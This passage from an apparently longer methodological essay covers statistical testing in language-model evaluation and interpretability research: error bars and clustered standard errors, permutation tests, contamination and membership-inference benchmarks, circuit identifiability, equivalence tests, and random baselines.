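As in the earlier example with "chess" and "tennis" sentences, a researcher can run a model on the same prompt under both conditions. For a deterministic measurement, such as the probability of the correct answer, comparing the two runs gives the exact effect on that prompt. A single clear difference then refutes the sharp null hypothesis without a statistical test, though uncertainty remains about other things.

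| Source of randomness | What the researcher can repeat | What remains unknown otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | The comparison on new prompts | Whether the effect extends to other prompts |
| Sampling of outputs | Each prompt, several times | Whether a difference on one prompt was luck |
| Training seed | The training run | Whether a training method has the effect, or only this model |
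| Grader | The grading of the same answers | Whether the scores reflect the answers |

Adding prompts does not correct a grader's bias. If an AI judge gives longer answers higher scores and one condition makes answers longer, a larger experiment will only make the misleading difference more statistically significant.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population and shows how the first two sources combine. With n questions and K sampled answers to each, the variance of the average score is

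(V + S/K)/n,

where V is how much the model's true success rate varies between questions and S is the average variance from sampling an answer. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. Sampling four answers per question instead of one then halves the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. After that, the researcher needs more questions.

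Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always gives its most likely answer, removes S but can increase V. On true/false questions with the same success rates, the model would get each question either always right or always wrong. V would then be 1/4, the same as the total variance with one sampled answer. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise. When the answer is a single token, the researcher can use its probability as the score, which removes S without increasing V.

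### Repeated answers are not new prompts

Treating every sampled answer as a separate observation can make a result look far too significant. Suppose a steering vector raises a model's success rate from 50% to 80% on six prompts and lowers it from 50% to 20% on four others. The researcher samples 100 answers per prompt in each condition, and the average success rate rises by 6 points.

Flipping the signs of the 1,000 differences independently gives a p-value of about 0.007. Flipping the signs of each prompt's 100 differences together gives about 0.75, because ten fair coin tosses often split six to four or more unevenly. The first test correctly rejects the sharp null hypothesis, since the vector changes the success rate on all ten prompts. But there are only ten observations, one per prompt, for testing whether the vector tends to help on prompts like these.

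Questions can also come in groups. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem in several languages. Scores in a group tend to rise and fall together, so Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which account for this. On results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, 1.88 times for MGSM and 1.10 times for RACE-H, another reading test. If the ratio for DROP also held for a comparison between two equally good models, an ordinary 5% test would find a significant difference about half the time. The equivalent precaution in a sign-flip test is to flip the signs of all the differences in a group together.

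Pairing makes a comparison more precise, because two models usually score poorly on the same questions. When their scores are equally variable, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between them. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller puts the reduction at a third, but the paper's formula gives a half. Miller's estimate of 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time should therefore be 727.

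This advice is not yet standard practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small. Its own method resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any significant difference is a false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, uses only decades-old statistical methods.

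### Comparing whole distributions of outputs

When a researcher doesn't know in advance how a change will affect the outputs, no single score is an obvious choice. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares the outputs more broadly than one score would.

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k to an altered one.
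2. Convert each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity between pairs of answers.
3. Measure how far the similarities among the original answers differ from those between original and altered answers.
4. Shuffle the 2k answers into two new groups, repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and rank the real result.

The test assumes that the 2k answers are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Independent sampling guarantees this, unless the provider reuses stored answers or updates the model partway through. Shuffling the similarities instead of the answers would not be valid, because each answer contributes to many similarities.

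Rauba and colleagues told nine models to act in various roles while answering a medical question. Medical roles such as doctor or nurse should not change the answers much, while roles such as comedian or child should. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the answers changed significantly in none of the eight tests of medical roles and in five of the eight tests of other roles. For the seven smaller models, the answers changed significantly in seven of the 28 tests of medical roles and in six of the 28 tests of other roles. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust.

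That is weak evidence, because if the 36 results for medical roles were shuffled among the models, all seven significant ones would fall among the smaller models' results 14% of the time. The sharp null hypothesis is also almost certainly false for every model, since adding words to a prompt nearly always changes the probabilities slightly. A non-significant result may therefore only mean there were too few samples to detect the change. A claim of robustness would need a reversed null hypothesis, like the one suggested earlier for circuits.

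Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether a company that offers access to an open model is really running the published weights. Companies can cut costs by storing the weights less precisely, for example, without telling users. The test compares samples from the company with samples from the published weights. It treats two completions of a prompt as similar if they have the same characters or tokens in the same positions, and its statistic is

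average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between them.

The test statistic is near zero if both samples come from the same distribution. The researcher can obtain its null distribution by drawing more samples from the published weights or by shuffling completions between the two samples. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten completions per prompt, the test detected a typical modification 77.4% of the time.

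In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. At their 1% threshold, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. They counted a service as different only if it matched the weights at neither of two common levels of precision. A different distribution is not necessarily a worse one. On a programming test, the size of the difference accounted for only 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed. *DiFR* (2025) points out that tests like this check only whether outputs are statistically consistent with the reference model. Another option is to compare outputs generated with the same random seed.

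### Shuffling a benchmark's questions

Permutations can also reveal whether a model saw a benchmark during training. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) compare the probability a model gives to the whole benchmark file in its published order with the probabilities it gives to shuffled versions. If the questions are exchangeable and the model is independent of the benchmark, the published order is itself a random order, so its probability is equally likely to have any rank among the others. This holds even if the model prefers some orders, such as those that put similar questions together.

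With 100 shuffles, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/101, and each shuffle requires the model to process the whole benchmark again. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the benchmark into about 50 blocks. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order, then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. This version can give much smaller p-values, but it is only approximately valid.

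To measure the block test's power, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. The test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, and between 0.16 and 0.48 for the three that appeared once. In further experiments, the test was reliable only for sets that appeared around four times or more.

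Oren and colleagues then tested four public language models on seven benchmarks. The only p-value below 0.05 was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which is close to the threshold after a correction for 28 tests. The test assumes that a benchmark's questions are in random order, which was probably false for 14 of the 57 files in an eighth benchmark, MMLU. The test flagged those files for models that could not have seen them, because the models either predated MMLU or had trained only on biomedical papers. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark creators to shuffle their questions before publishing them, which would give the test the same secure basis as Fisher's tea experiment.

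The test can miss a model trained on paraphrases of the questions or on the same questions in a different order. Tests based on activations, such as Braun's, do not depend on that order.

### Detecting training data: a reversal

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. The simplest attack measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict their training data better than other text. To evaluate an attack, researchers apply it to texts from the training data (members) and to other texts (non-members), and report an AUROC.

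In 2023, membership inference attacks on large language models seemed to work well, with an AUROC of up to 0.88. But few developers release a random sample of text withheld from training, so researchers had assembled their own sets of non-members (text the model was not trained on). WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members, so an attack could do well on it by detecting the date.

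In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, whose developers had withheld a random part of the data from training. Most AUROC scores were below 0.6. For the largest model, the best attack scored 0.579 on Wikipedia articles. When they replaced the withheld articles (the non-members) with articles written after August 2023, the same attack scored 0.796. The model and the source of the members had not changed, so the improvement came from the new non-members.

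Two other teams tried to identify members without using the model. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a classifier on word counts. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, mainly by using years in the text, but scored close to 0.5 on random splits of Pythia's data. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, beat the best published attack on all eight datasets they examined.

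| Dataset | Measure | Best attack using the model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Images and captions (LAION-MI) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv papers one month apart | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

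The margin in the last row is too small to mean much, but papers only a month apart can differ in recognizable ways. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and papers from that month were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a tag for a March conference deadline.

A successful blind method proves that members and non-members are not exchangeable. Das and colleagues also conclude that the published attacks exploited these differences, but less effectively. A blind method's higher score alone does not prove this, because an attack could still have used other clues. The experiment by Duan and colleagues is more direct evidence, because an attack's score rose when the dates differed.

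Matching the two groups afterwards is difficult. One team had matched its Gutenberg books by original publication year, but the website had changed its standard introductory text, and the word-count classifier scored nearly 1. It still scored 0.89 after Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of every book. Removing non-members that share many phrases with the training data can also make the groups easier to tell apart, because the remaining texts are unusual. When Duan and colleagues did this, the simplest attack's AUROC on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666.

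*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the matching problem by using a model saved partway through training. Because the developers had shuffled the training data, the texts that came before that point (members) and after it (non-members) were exchangeable. Across six attacks and five sizes of Pythia model, the AUROC was between 0.487 and 0.513, never significantly above 0.5. The standard error was 0.013, so a very weak signal could have gone undetected. Wang and colleagues also note that another team has succeeded with an attack that takes far more computation, because it requires training many additional models for comparison.

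The most recent benchmark, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to the attacks. It matched members and non-members on word use and, where possible, on date and quality. A word-count classifier averaged 0.50, while the best attack that needs no labelled examples averaged 0.68 over four sizes of the OLMo 2 model. That attack did best on curated mathematics problems and averaged only 0.59 on text from the main stage of training. Deliberately mismatching the two groups changed some attacks' scores by as much as 0.42.

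Some of the 0.68 may come from the choice of texts. *OLMo-Detect* excludes non-members that share many phrases with the training data. Duan and colleagues did the same, and their AUROC rose. A text with few familiar phrases may be harder for any language model to predict, even if a word-count classifier detects nothing unusual about it. Researchers could check this by running the same attacks on a model that had trained on neither group. An AUROC well above 0.5 would have to come from differences between the texts.

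## What rejecting a null hypothesis says about an explanation

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain circuit is how a language model does a task. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than each of 999 random circuits of the same size, so p = 0.001. To infer the claim from this p-value, the researcher needs five premises.

1. A score this high would be rare if the null hypothesis were true.
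2. The null hypothesis is false, and the score is not a rare coincidence.
3. If the null hypothesis is false, the claimed relation exists.
4. The circuit reproduces enough of the behaviour to explain it.
5. No incompatible explanation does equally well.

A small p-value means the score would be rare under the null hypothesis, provided that the circuit and the random draws are exchangeable under that hypothesis and any search is repeated inside each draw. The probability that the score is a coincidence also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. If one candidate circuit in 1,000 is real, and real ones always pass at p = 0.001, only about half of the circuits that pass will be real. The null hypothesis that the circuit is one more random draw can also be false for an uninteresting reason, such as the circuit containing more active components than most draws.

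*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways an interpretability result can fail. A randomization test reliably detects only some of them.

| Failure | Example | Does a randomization test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The best of 1,000 noise features looks like a chess detector | Yes, if every shuffle repeats the search |
| Poor fit | A circuit reproduces 30% of the behaviour, and random circuits reproduce 1% | No |
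| Several explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits each reproduce all of the behaviour | No |
| Measuring something other than what is claimed | A sentiment probe relies on the words of a review, not on anything the network learned | Only if the random objects preserve the words |

Estimation error also includes variation between training runs, which shuffling one network's data cannot reveal. To assess poor fit, the paper recommends reporting the error that remains in the best explanation of the chosen kind. If the best linear probe predicts a property badly, it is not a good description just because it beats random probes.

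The paper also suggests that comparisons with randomized networks close much of the gap between what is measured and what is claimed. This seems overstated, because a probe can be more accurate on the trained network than it is with shuffled labels or on any random network, even if the trained network never uses the property. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

### Two pathways, either of which is enough

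*Identifiability* means that the available observations fit only one explanation. The same paper shows how it can fail in a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. To run a circuit alone, the researcher sets every component outside it to 0. The circuit containing only A still outputs X, and so does the circuit containing only B.

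Now suppose that A and B belong to a network of 1,000 components, and that the other 998 do not affect this output. A researcher compares the circuit {A} with 999 random circuits of one component each. About two of them will perform as well as {A}, because they consist of A or B, so p is about 0.003. The circuit {B} gets a similar p-value. Both tests correctly reject the null hypothesis, but neither shows that its circuit is the whole mechanism.

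Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because {A} and {B} are equally small. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats the two alike can choose between them. Preferring the smallest circuit would also discard {A, B}, the only circuit that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. In the table, an intervention on a component outside a circuit has no effect on that circuit's output.

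| | No intervention | Set A to 1 | Set B to 1 | Set A to 0 | Set B to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | X | 1 | 1 | X | X |
| Circuit {A, B} | X | 1 | 1 | X | X |
| Circuit {A} | X | 1 | X | 0 | X |
| Circuit {B} | X | X | 1 | X | 0 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's proof relies on setting A or B to 1. When X is 0, this is the same as copying the component's activation from a run in which X is 1, so it is an interchange intervention. When X is 0 and the researcher sets B to 1, {A} gives the wrong output.

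Setting components to 0 also separates the circuits, but only if the researcher compares each circuit's prediction with the network's output. Many searches instead keep the components whose removal changes the output. Such a search would keep neither A nor B here, because removing either one leaves the other working. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the reverse happens if the output requires both A and B. Disrupting either one then changes the output, but restoring only one in a disrupted network has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a general version of this result, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines both kinds of intervention to recover complete circuits.

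If at least one candidate explanation predicts everything correctly, adding interventions can only shrink the set of candidates that do. In a large network, the right interventions are hard to find because a redundant pathway may be active only in certain contexts.

### How many explanations fit a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit trained networks. They started with a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every circuit.

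They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interchange interventions separate the candidates in the A-or-B network, but they did not separate the two XOR algorithms here.

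The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

XOR has only four input combinations, so a wrong circuit has few chances to fail. A language model's behaviour on varied text would rule out more circuits, but the model also contains far more candidates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to large models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

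### Effect size when data are cheap

An interpretability researcher can often collect a million activations in an afternoon. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), from the American Statistical Association, warns that with enough data, even a negligible effect can be statistically significant. Suppose a probe is right 50.5% of the time when chance is 50%. With 1,000 independent held-out examples, p is 0.38. With 100,000 it is 0.0008, and with a million it is below 10⁻²², although the probe is still nearly useless.

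Measuring the effect in standard deviations of the null distribution has a similar drawback, because the standard deviation can be tiny, as it was in the geography experiment. The gap is more informative when reported in the units of the claim, such as percentage points of accuracy or the share of a behaviour that disappears after an ablation.

### Showing that a difference is negligible

Researchers also make claims of absence, for example that a component plays no part in a task. A non-significant result is not enough to establish such a claim, and the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* points out that no finite experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. An *equivalence test* can show that the effect is smaller than a stated margin.

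1. Choose the margin before seeing the results. For example, a change of less than 2 percentage points might be too small to matter.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the true change is −2 points or lower.
3. Test the null hypothesis that the true change is +2 points or higher.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject at the 5% threshold.

This gives the same answer as checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. With paired results, a researcher can run the sign-flip test twice, first adding 2 points to every difference and testing whether the average is above zero, then subtracting 2 points from every original difference and testing whether the average is below zero. Both tests are exact if the differences are distributed symmetrically around their average.

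Here are four invented results for the change in accuracy after an ablation.

| Estimated change | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within ±2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −7.6 to +5.6 | no | no |
| −0.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 | no | yes |
| −1.0 | −1.7 to −0.3 | yes | yes |
| −3.0 | −3.7 to −2.3 | yes | no |

Neither of the first two results is significant, but only the result of −0.2 supports a claim that the component hardly matters. The interval around −1.0 is wide enough to include a loss of 7 points.

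A difference can also be statistically significant but small enough to count as equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, which is within the equivalence margin of 10. The paper calls them "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent". A reader who thinks that 4 points matter can reject the margin and still use the measured differences.

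The margin needs a justification. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares linear and non-linear probes with a margin of 0.03, which is twice the variation it tolerates among its best layers. It also counts each of its ten models, rather than each token, as one observation. For *PRISM* (2026), which studies interventions on models that use software tools, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the results were in. All five comparisons fell within it, but the paper rightly calls this exploratory, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a margin wide enough to contain them.

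In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, and an equivalence test put any advantage over chance below 0.0015. A model trained to report such changes scored nearly 1 in the same set-up, so the experiment could have detected the ability to report them.

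A bound this tight is possible only if the answers hardly ever differed between paired runs. If the models had answered yes or no at random, the standard error alone would have been about 0.0033. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same answer, yet its stated confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The equivalence therefore applies to the yes-or-no answers, but not to all the information in the models' outputs.

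### What a random baseline refutes

Researchers disagree about what it means when a method succeeds on a random network or with a random dictionary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such results false positives. Sutter and colleagues write that causal abstraction is "vacuous" without constraints on the alignment map. On this view, a method that also succeeds in these random cases has shown nothing about learned computation.

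Leo Gao, who has worked on SAEs, attributes the results on random transformers to "problems with SAE evaluation methodology" and would bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from trained ones. He is quoted in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the results. The discussion also quotes Anthropic on its 2023 control with a random network, in which researchers found many single-token features and others they could not make sense of.

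The evidence supports this reply. For example, Heap and colleagues found that only the trained network had well-explained features that were active on many different tokens. They also changed their paper's title from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* to one about the metrics. But if the metric is at fault, high scores on it were never good evidence of learned features.

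Another reply is that the structure in random networks is real. Christopher Potts (2026) argues in *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a comic song about interpretability, that large activation vectors will contain directions that correlate with almost any target. He says these features are "truly represented" but do not seem significant to us. He prefers to test whether a finding generalizes to new cases, and in his experience structure from random networks does not. He accepts that this test may not be enough for powerful non-linear methods. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, such methods succeeded on random networks even with held-out examples.

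A third reply is that usefulness is the right test. Makelov and colleagues argued that distributed alignment search can find illusory structure by activating pathways that are dormant in normal use. Wu and colleagues, including Potts, answered that the resulting explanations still allow prediction and control. Potts now thinks that the structure is real but that its relevance is a hard philosophical question. A pathway that no input activates may be perfectly good for steering, but it is irrelevant to a claim about how the network normally produces its answers.

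Showing that an explanation is useful also requires comparing it with a baseline. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites studies in which logistic regression beat probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and prompting beat SAE steering. The steering result is still in dispute, because another paper reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

The critics are right that a passing score is weak evidence, but this doesn't show that the method finds nothing. Suppose a score passes some threshold in 95% of networks that have learned a property and in 90% of those that have not. Passing then raises the odds that a network has learned the property only slightly, by a factor of 95/90, or about 1.06.

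### Proposals for certifying findings

Several 2026 papers propose stronger guarantees than a p-value. *Certified Circuits* (2026) runs circuit discovery on versions of a dataset with examples randomly deleted, and leaves components undecided where the evidence is unstable. It guarantees that the certified circuit would stay the same after a limited number of changes to the dataset. This addresses estimation error but not identifiability, because a procedure that always chose {A} over {B} would be perfectly stable.

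*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software that proves properties of neural networks to find circuits in vision models. These circuits provably agree with the whole network over a continuous region of inputs, not just on sampled ones. In the A-or-B network, {A} would pass that test too. The paper also offers guarantees that hold when activations outside the circuit vary. {A} could fail to meet these if the permitted values for B include 1.

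*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* proposes comparing every SAE stability score with random dictionaries as standard practice, and treating comparisons between training runs as dependent. For example, the ten pairs formed from five runs are not ten independent observations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits equally well, instead of picking one. For the A-or-B network without interventions, they would report that either pathway is sufficient. Bugaud gives sample-size guidelines for each stage of the Predict-Intervene-Validate procedure, so that a failed prediction is informative.

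In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for review to continue after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made them hard to compare. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose a shared platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, and a system that would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If a later experiment undermined an assumption, readers could trace which other claims it affected.
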